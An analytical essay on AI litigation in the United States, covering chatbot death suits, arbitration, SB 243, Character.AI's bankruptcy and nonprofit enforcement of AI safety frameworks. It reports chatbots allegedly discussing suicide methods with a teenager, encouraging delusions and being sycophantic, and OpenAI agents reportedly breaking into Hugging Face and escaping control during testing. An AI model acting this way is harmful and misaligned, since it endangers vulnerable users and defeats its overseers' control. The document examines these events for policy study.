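| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida, 2024) | Mother of a 14-year-old who died | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive practices | Damages; changes to the app | Settled, terms undisclosed |
| *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (Texas, 2024) | Parents of an autistic teenager who harmed himself | The same two | Defective product, negligence | Damages; the app taken offline until safe | Settled, terms undisclosed |
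| *Raine v. OpenAI* (California, 2025) | Parents of a 16-year-old who died | Edelson; Tech Justice Law | Defective product, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death | Damages; age checks, parental controls, outside audits | No reported verdict |
| *Brooks v. OpenAI* (California, 2025) | A surviving user who developed delusions | Tech Justice Law; Social Media Victims Law Center | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Damages; safeguards for other users | No reported verdict |
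| *Habib v. OpenAI* (California, 2026) | Family of a 15-year-old who died | The same two | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death, encouraging suicide | Damages | Filed in October |

Garcia's lawyers relied on ordinary product-liability law. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the app could count as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, such as a lack of age checks, rather than in the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also kept Google in the case, partly because Garcia alleged it had supplied a component of the product.

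In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. No appeals court had considered Judge Conway's ruling by then, so it remains the view of one trial judge.

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, and the company has contested what caused it. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say the chatbot also discouraged him from confiding in them and discussed suicide methods with him. A jury would have to decide how much ChatGPT's design contributed to his death, which is usually the hardest issue in a suicide case.

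Lawyers have since taken on a wider range of injuries. In November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI on the same day, four over deaths and three for survivors. One survivor was Allan Brooks, an Ontario man whom ChatGPT had convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery. The 2026 cases include several about medical advice. In May, parents sued over their son's drug overdose. In October, another couple alleged that ChatGPT had designed their daughter's schedule for coming off her epilepsy medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported that a Californian with bipolar disorder sued over delusions and self-harm.

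Tech Justice Law and its partner firms filed four complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, adding to the dozen they had already filed (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California has coordinated many of these cases before one San Francisco court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination makes each further case cheaper because the lawyers can share documents, expert witnesses and rulings.

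No jury appears to have reached a verdict in a chatbot death case by early December 2026. In the nearest comparable case, a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable in March 2026 for their design choices, a theory very close to the one in *Raine*. The verdict gives lawyers a reason to keep filing. However, chatbots write their own replies rather than showing other people's posts, and each side will argue that this difference helps its case.

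### Who chooses the cases and who can settle them

In most of these cases, a law firm that needs to be paid works with a nonprofit that wants to change the law. The firms have to be selective because they may have to pay investigators and experts for years, but a death, a long chat log and a rich defendant make a case worth the risk.

The Social Media Victims Law Center is a law firm founded in 2021 to bring product-liability claims against technology companies. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, had spent much of his career on asbestos cases. Edelson, the Raines' firm, is better known for privacy class actions, including one that won $650 million from Facebook under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Edelson therefore has experience with both types of claim that matter here, claims over large injuries to a few people and claims for fixed sums for many people who may have lost nothing.

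Tech Justice Law is a nonprofit whose lawyers represent clients directly. In the October suits, it partnered with the Social Media Victims Law Center for the Habib family and with McKool Smith, a commercial trial firm, for two adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In the overdose case, its partners included a Yale Law School clinic. McKool Smith's involvement suggests that commercial firms without a mission in this field now expect the cases to be profitable.

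The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative design, provides expertise and publicity but does not represent the families in court. In *Policy in Action*, it tells supporters that it helped launch the suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, describes the suits as a way to set precedents on product liability and the First Amendment, and asks for donations. A prominent case can therefore bring a nonprofit donations even if the nonprofit never recovers legal fees.

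None of these organisations can settle a case alone. Under the professional rules for American lawyers, the client decides whether to accept an offer, and an outside group that helps with a case may not direct the lawyer's judgement. If a firm negotiates one deal for many clients, each client has to give informed consent. A court normally also has to approve a settlement for an injured child. In a class action, by contrast, a few named plaintiffs represent everyone else, and a judge reviews the deal the lawyers have made.

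In practice, the lawyers have a lot of influence, because they know what similar cases are worth and few grieving parents want to go through a trial against their advice. But the client's priorities still come before the nonprofit's. *Garcia* was unusually well suited to setting a precedent on whether the First Amendment protects chatbots, but the family was entitled to settle, and the settlement ended the case before an appeal. An organisation suing in its own name to enforce a safety framework would not face the same conflict.

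The nonprofits have more influence over what a case asks for at the start. Tech Justice Law published a guide to remedies for social media and chatbot cases in May 2026. The *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that it filed for Brooks seeks both damages and an order to protect other users. Lawyers paid only from damages would earn little from such an order, though it can add pressure on the company to settle.

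### Rushed testing as evidence

Although the Raines did not have to prove that OpenAI broke any rule about testing, they alleged that it moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to May 2024 to come a day before a Google event. They alleged that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time. The seven suits of November 2025 repeated the claim about shortened tests and added that OpenAI had received internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users.

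Such allegations support a negligence claim, because a company that skipped precautions it had planned looks careless. They also help a plaintiff seek punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Against a company, that means showing what its senior people knew or approved. When the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025, they accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct, citing changes to its published guidelines for model behaviour that had ChatGPT keep talking to a suicidal user instead of refusing to discuss suicide, as it once had.

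The best example of safety evidence in the case comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Raines' complaint, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 per cent of the time when OpenAI tested it on single prompts. OpenAI's August 2025 report on its next model, GPT-5, put GPT-4o's figure for longer conversations at 73.5 per cent. Since Adam Raine had talked to ChatGPT for months, his parents could argue that OpenAI had used the wrong test.

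The Raines' suit is encouraging for people who want private suits to enforce catastrophic-risk duties. Their lawyers read a technical report closely, found a weakness in how the developer had tested its model, and explained it in terms a jury could follow. They could do the same with a transparency report under SB 53. A breach of a safety framework would also be easier to prove in one respect. The Raines have to show that better testing would probably have changed what happened to their son, whereas a plaintiff who sues over a skipped test only has to show that the developer promised the test and did not run it.

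But injury lawyers would be much more able than motivated to investigate violations of the frontier statutes, which are about catastrophes. They investigate the tests that relate to their client's injury, which so far means tests for self-harm, delusions and bad medical advice. If OpenAI had also neglected its biological-weapons tests, the Raines would gain little by proving it, and a judge could refuse to order the company to hand over the records because they had nothing to do with Adam's death.

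The evidence for an injury suit and for a breach of the company's safety framework overlaps mainly when the company shortened a release schedule. If managers allowed one week for all of a model's tests, the emails about that decision could support a suicide case and also reveal that the company broke its framework. But the public might never see those emails, because courts commonly let the parties keep internal documents confidential before trial, and a settlement can keep them confidential permanently. An injury suit is therefore an unreliable way for a safety nonprofit or the Attorney General to learn of a breach, unless the case reaches trial or a judge unseals the documents.

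Public officials have made similar allegations in broader suits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida had sued on similar facts. They accuse the company of rushing out successive releases without enough safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A family suing over a conversation with ChatGPT would have no reason to include that count.

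Injury suits can still make products safer. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine complaint, and Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for these changes. The changes addressed the danger that had led to the suits. A developer that expects large verdicts might improve its testing in general, or only the tests that plaintiffs ask about.

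### Users without a serious injury

Far more users have a small complaint, such as a misleading safety claim, a missing disclosure or unwanted use of their data. These complaints usually depend on a class action or something like it. On 13 October 2026, for instance, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in a California federal court over how OpenAI acquires children's data. Like the biometric cases, the suit concerns privacy.

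Many such suits are subject to arbitration clauses in terms of service, which usually rule out class actions. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that federal law protects these clauses in consumer contracts even when state law forbids class-action bans. So if California added damages of $1,000 per user to SB 53, it could not simply exempt those claims from arbitration, and only Congress could do so reliably. The million-user class action over a late report would often shrink to the few users who had opted out of the clause.

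Claims over serious injuries are more likely to reach court. Parents suing over their own loss usually never agreed to the company's terms, and California lets minors cancel most contracts. But the mother known as A.F. told the US Senate in *Testimony of A.F* (2025) that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had supposedly accepted its terms at 15, and that it relied on a clause limiting its liability to $100. Even a weak argument for arbitration can delay a family's case for months.

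Lawyers have used these arbitration clauses against companies through mass arbitration, in which one firm files thousands of individual claims at once and the company has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 each, the fees alone came to about $9.5 million. A company facing that bill may settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

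Developers have adapted their terms to limit these fees. OpenAI's 2024 terms group similar claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Under those terms, the 5,010 DoorDash claims would form 101 batches, and at the same price per set of fees, the total would fall to about $192,000. That removes most of the pressure to settle early. Lawyers still have to find and sign up every client, which is more worthwhile when each person's claim is worth thousands of dollars than when the claim is over a late report.

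The California Supreme Court held in 2017 that a company cannot use an arbitration clause to take away a consumer's right to seek an order protecting the general public. A California subscriber who paid because of a false safety claim could therefore still seek an order against further false claims. She would need a nonprofit, or a lawyer willing to work for a fee award, to take the case.

### SB 243, a private right with an injury requirement

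California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, already provides a private right of action for safety duties that resemble the frontier duties on a small scale. It covers companion chatbots, which the statute defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and publish its details online.

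Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. The Daily Journal pointed out that the statute sets no civil penalties for public officials to collect. It therefore depends on private plaintiffs much more than the frontier laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that the private right of action had drawn attention because it could lead to large damages claims.

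No suit based mainly on SB 243 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The law is eleven months old and does not cover earlier conduct, so it does not apply to *Garcia*, *Raine* or the suits of November 2025. A bereaved family also has little reason to sue for the statute's $1,000 when it can claim millions for negligence. It might still add an SB 243 claim to a larger case, because the statute lets plaintiffs recover legal fees and a violation helps to show negligence.

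The injury requirement probably matters more than either. Only people who have been hurt can collect the $1,000 minimum payment. If an operator forgets to post its suicide protocol, anyone can see the breach online, but it harms hardly anyone. If the operator has no working protocol and a suicidal user receives no referral to a crisis line, the user or his family may have a strong claim. The requirement therefore leads lawyers to focus on failures that hurt someone rather than on missing web pages. It also makes class actions harder, since each member's injury may need separate proof.

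The original law required operators to remind users they knew were minors to take a break every three hours. If courts counted each missed reminder as a separate violation, a teenager could claim $200,000 for 200 missed reminders, as long as he could show that the omissions injured him. That would be enough to interest a firm in a case without a death or a hospital stay.

A legislature could prevent suits over late reports by copying SB 243's injury requirement into a frontier AI statute. But the requirement would also block almost every useful catastrophic-risk case, such as a suit over a skipped biological-weapons test.

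California has since made its chatbot duties more like those in the frontier statutes. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine (Brinsa, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, 2026). From July 2027, operators that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks of a new chatbot before releasing it and publish a child safety policy, and the law also provides for independent audits, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). The Raines' case evidently helped persuade legislators and also put pressure on OpenAI. The new assessments cover harm to children, including psychological harm and invasion of privacy, so they too reflect the injuries that families have sued over.

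### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A claim is worth no more than the defendant can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told the court that possible litigation costs and dealings with regulators had contributed, but it would probably have been in financial trouble even without the lawsuits. It spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, according to figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration and that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays.

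A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private suits against the company, including those over injuries. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI announced that it would seek to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which normally means the buyer does not take on old injury cases. The victims must instead seek payment from the sale proceeds.

Those proceeds look small. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that in the December auction one bidder offered more than $32 million for the platform and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales will raise about $45 million if the court approves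 both after its hearing on 7 and 8 December and Disney pays entirely in cash. Secured lenders and the professionals running the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured users share what remains with other ordinary creditors. At a hypothetical 20 cents on the dollar, a family with a $10 million judgment would receive $2 million, less the lawyers' share. Insurance might add something, but lawyers choosing their next case could not count on it.

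Garcia's lawyers had protected themselves against a defendant's bankruptcy by suing Google as well. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that took Character.AI's founders and dozens of its staff, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A small company's bankruptcy does not usually stop a suit against a wealthy co-defendant, so future plaintiffs have a strong reason to look for an investor, supplier or parent company to sue. They also have a reason to sue OpenAI rather than a start-up with a worse product.

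Under the frontier statutes, this bias would do limited damage at first, because the strictest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. But a fast-growing developer can have large revenues and still lose billions, which may leave little money for victims. The smaller developers that the statutes partly cover would be the least attractive defendants, even if one of them released an unusually dangerous model. A nonprofit seeking only a court order to run a test would care less about the developer's finances, though it could not force an insolvent developer to keep paying for a safety team.

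Public officials are in a stronger position than private plaintiffs when a developer goes bankrupt, because bankruptcy law generally lets governments keep enforcing safety and consumer-protection rules while private suits are on hold. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The company has since said that it will not transfer accounts belonging to users under 18 to the buyer.

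## Case record: AI safety and civil rights organisations

Few organisations both worry about catastrophic AI risk and employ lawyers to sue over it. Most AI safety nonprofits do research, lobby legislators or check whether developers keep their promises. Civil rights groups have much more money and litigation experience, but they mostly use both to fight discrimination, surveillance and censorship.

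### LASST

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, is the closest to a specialist. Tyler Whitmer founded it in 2024, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. He had spent more than 15 years at Quinn Emanuel, a large trial firm. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) describes LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI. Impact-litigation groups choose cases to change the law or an industry's conduct.

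LASST says on its fundraising page that it focuses mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. The page does not list its budget, staff size or main funders. LASST employs at least one other lawyer, Ben Rashkovich. One supporter's public appeal for LASST and the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had raised $490, so larger donors presumably pay for the litigation.

Most of LASST's known work has not involved suing anyone. It has often filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. An amicus does not need standing and spends far less than a plaintiff, but cannot ask the court for an order of its own.

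| Action | LASST's role | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Suit, September 2026 | Plaintiff | OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face |
| Suit, November 2026 | Whitmer is one of the lawyers for four other nonprofits | Five companies' development of more capable models |
| Amicus brief in *xAI v. Bonta* | Led a coalition | California's law on disclosing training data |
| Amicus brief in *Musk v. Altman* | Helped the nonprofit Encode to write it | OpenAI's restructuring |
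| Amicus brief in an early case on AI agents | Whitmer wrote it | The spread of AI agents |
| Amicus briefs in cases about the origins of COVID-19 | Organised a group of scientists | Dangerous research on pathogens |
| Open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Co-author | OpenAI's restructuring |

The letters may have achieved the most so far. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's mission, so LASST and its allies had to persuade the attorneys general to act, as a watchdog must under SB 53. LASST says its work helped convince OpenAI to drop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. Elon Musk's lawsuit and objections from former employees also put pressure on OpenAI, so it is unclear how much the letters contributed.

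That success would be hard to repeat with a safety framework. OpenAI needed the two attorneys general to accept its restructuring, so they had a lot of influence before it happened. A developer does not need California's permission to release a model, so a letter about a skipped test is easier to ignore.

LASST also gives free legal advice to people inside AI companies who are thinking of reporting wrongdoing. One of them could tell LASST about a breach that no outsider can see, but lawyer-client confidentiality would prevent LASST from building a case on that information without the client's consent.

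### The suit to stop new models

In the November suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Whitmer as one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, alongside former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin and the firm that represents LASST in its own suit.

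The plaintiffs describe five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

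They also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from carrying out or directing research into such systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). To show an injury, they say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with threats from the defendants' systems (Dino, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, 2026). California's courts are more open to that argument than federal courts are.

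None of these four groups is seeking damages, and two work mainly on issues other than AI safety. Catastrophic risk can therefore attract plaintiffs from outside that field, although none of the four is a traditional civil rights organisation.

The breadth of the request is a weakness, because a judge who would readily order a company to run a test it had promised may refuse to decide whether five companies can develop their next models. The plaintiffs have no right to sue for a breach of a safety framework, so they have to argue that whole lines of research are unlawful. A private right of action under SB 53 would let a group like this ask for a much narrower order that a court could supervise more easily.

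In September Florida's attorney general made a similar request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after that filing and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. OpenAI was also dealing with several security incidents at the time, so the filing may not have been the main reason for the pause.

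### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The closest thing to a private SB 53 case began in February 2026, when the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could not sue, but its complaint suggests what a nonprofit might argue in court.

The complaint started from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to rate its models for dangerous capabilities. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High in any category without safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said it was treating a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

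For a model with that rating, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

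OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies.

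Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026.

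This allegation was about risk management, but the Midas Project made it by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, without a leak or access to the model. The three tests for predicting private suits give a mixed result. An outsider could see the alleged breach, and part of the dispute is about the meaning of a sentence, which judges decide all the time. If a judge adopted the Midas Project's reading, the remaining question would be whether OpenAI had put the safeguards in place, which its own records should show. If the judge adopted OpenAI's reading, experts would have to argue about how autonomous the model was and whether the proxy tests were any good.

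Without statutory damages, nobody would have made money from the case, but the Midas Project pursued it anyway. A court order might have come too late to matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, five months after GPT-5.3-Codex, and a contested lawsuit usually takes years. So a nonprofit would have to ask for an order covering future models or persuade a judge to act before trial.

#### What happened after the Hugging Face breach

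The breach weakened OpenAI's position on later models. Its agents had reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The breach does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, since one of the models involved was more advanced and unreleased.

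Johnston and Calvin also argued that the models had probably reached Critical, the highest rating in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston admitted that the threshold left room for dispute. It refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have been severe enough. Vague wording can leave even a watchdog that wants to enforce a framework unsure whether a company has violated it.

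In September the Midas Project found a more straightforward problem: OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any risk tiers for them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which committed it to giving each new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

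OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger most relevant to the summer's incidents.

A plaintiff could easily show that the tiers were missing from the published reports. OpenAI might answer that it had assigned them privately, which would leave a dispute about disclosure. If it had not assigned them at all, it would have broken a promise about how it manages risk. A nonprofit could sue over the missing tiers and use discovery to find out whether OpenAI had assigned them. The disclosure case would then lead into a catastrophic-risk case, and the nonprofit would not need a lawyer working on contingency.

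Another difficulty is that OpenAI has two frameworks. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the newer document as covering specific legal obligations. If only the newer document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the promise to halt development would be binding only as far as OpenAI repeated it there. This would let developers keep their most ambitious promises in a voluntary document. A plaintiff could still argue that a broken voluntary promise made the company's public statements about catastrophic risk misleading, but that is a harder claim.

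#### The attorney general's suit

California sued OpenAI on 15 November, nine months after the first complaint, over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, not SB 53, though a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

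Bonta makes the kind of allegation a framework case would involve. He accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public by saying it tested models under strict control. He also reports that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state had trouble getting that information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A nonprofit could not issue subpoenas before suing, so it would start with less evidence than the state had. This favours claims based on published documents, such as the two the Midas Project made.

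### What civil rights groups sue over

*ACLU v. Clearview AI* is the best example of a civil rights organisation using a private right of action against an AI company. Clearview collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sold police forces and companies a tool that used them to identify people. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups that work with immigrants, sex workers and survivors of abuse sued Clearview in an Illinois court under the state's biometric privacy law. Their lawyers included Edelson, the firm that later represented the Raine family.

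Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its collection of public photos. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the parties settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals across the United States access to its face database. It also agreed not to sell access to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Federal agencies and police forces in other states could still buy access.

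The Illinois law provides for statutory damages, but the ACLU and its allies sued to change Clearview's conduct. Other plaintiffs brought class actions against Clearview for money. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave that class a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million by the parties' estimate. A group of state attorneys general had objected, partly because the deal did not restrict Clearview's conduct. The two settlements suggest that nonprofits and class lawyers want different things even when they sue the same defendant under the same statute.

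More recent cases also concern people whom an AI system has judged or watched:

- **Hiring:** Derek Mobley says that software from Workday screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Private lawyers brought the case, and civil rights groups have followed it closely.
- **Promotion:** in March 2025 the ACLU of Colorado filed complaints with state and federal agencies against Intuit and HireVue. Its client, a deaf Indigenous woman, says that an automated video interview cost her a promotion and that the feedback told her to practise active listening.
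- **Surveillance:** in October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helped three trade unions sue the federal government over its use of AI to monitor the social media posts of people with visas.

None of these groups needs a frontier AI statute to bring such cases. Employment law already lets rejected applicants sue, and the Constitution lets people sue the government over surveillance that punishes speech. Where the law on automated decisions is weaker, civil rights groups would rather have a right to enforce a statute like Colorado's SB 26-189 than a frontier AI statute. SB 26-189 will apply from January 2027 to businesses that use automated tools in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

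Statutes about catastrophic risk offer civil rights organisations very little by comparison. A hiring tool could reject a million qualified people because of their race without coming near California's threshold for a catastrophe. The ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so it would not cover a false claim that a model treats everyone fairly.

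A developer's framework might contain promises that interest these groups more. For example, OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation could cover attempts to mislead voters, depending on how the company defines it. But a court might find such a promise unenforceable under SB 53, because the statute defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control.

Civil rights groups would therefore probably make little use of a right to sue under the current frontier statutes. If legislators added duties on discrimination or surveillance, the groups with the most experience in court would have a reason to use the right, but they would use it to enforce those new duties.

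### Where the groups agree: *xAI v. Bonta*

Safety and civil liberties groups have worked together on disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to publish a short summary of their training data. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed.

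In the summer of 2026 LASST led a coalition of 29 organisations and individuals that filed an amicus brief supporting California. LASST's list of signatories includes AI safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project, child-protection groups such as Fairplay and Heat Initiative, and two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. Performers' representatives and law professors also signed.

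The organisations agreed because each had a use for the same information. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the interests that the brief attributes to California, including informed consumers, public health, personal privacy and preventing the sexual exploitation of children. The last is relevant because researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in AI training data. The coalition compared the summaries to ingredient labels and argued that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business.

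The case matters for any private right of action because the judges' reasoning could also apply to the frontier statutes. xAI wants the appeal court to use strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. The trial judge used an intermediate test, and the coalition favours a lenient one that courts apply to factual statements about products. If the court adopted xAI's approach, developers could challenge California, New York and Illinois laws that require them to publish frameworks and transparency reports, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Rashkovich, LASST's senior counsel, expected California to win.

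If xAI won a broad ruling, private plaintiffs would lose the disclosure duties that are easiest to enforce, and they would have fewer published documents to support their other claims. The Midas Project based both of its main allegations on such documents.

The coalition is weaker evidence about who would sue, because a group can sign an amicus brief after a few hours, whereas a plaintiff may need years and a large budget. The ACLU and the EFF did not sign. That may mean nothing, but both often defend companies and individuals against laws that restrict or compel speech, so they might hesitate to enforce a disclosure duty. The signatories also agreed only that developers should publish information. A child-protection group that wants to know what is in the training data may not want to spend its money making a developer run a biological-weapons test.

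### Would donors set the priorities?

Nonprofits that seek no damages depend on donors, so a private right of action would give those donors some influence over enforcement. Voters cannot remove a donor for funding the wrong cases, as they can an attorney general for pursuing them.

The best-known warning comes from a privacy case. The technology investor Peter Thiel secretly funded the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against the news site Gawker, which had published an article about Thiel's sexuality. Hogan won $140 million in 2016 and Gawker went bankrupt. His lawyers had dropped a claim that might have made Gawker's insurer pay, a choice that made more sense for a funder who wanted to hurt Gawker than for a client who only wanted money.

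OpenAI has suspected its critics of something similar. In 2025, while Musk was suing the company, it subpoenaed Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments. Musk does not fund Encode, according to fundsforNGOs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoena as a standard way to gather information in litigation. OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics, including the Midas Project. A nonprofit that files its own suit must expect similar demands for its emails and the names of its donors.

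Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are major donors to AI safety and were early investors in Anthropic, a possible defendant. A nonprofit that relied on either of them for funding might be more comfortable suing OpenAI than Anthropic.

The record so far is consistent with that worry but does not confirm it. LASST's own suit and the Midas Project's SB 53 complaints all target OpenAI, but OpenAI also had the most serious publicly known incident and published the documents that made the complaints possible. In the November suit, Whitmer is helping to sue Anthropic along with its competitors, which a donor protecting an investment would be unlikely to want.

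Supporters of private suits can reply that somebody has to pay for cases that produce no money. Without statutory damages, no contingency-fee lawyer would have taken the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, because there were no damages to share. If donors do not fund such cases, either public officials enforce the duties or nobody does. A donor could influence which developer a nonprofit sues, but the nonprofit would still have to prove to a judge that the developer breached a duty the legislature chose.

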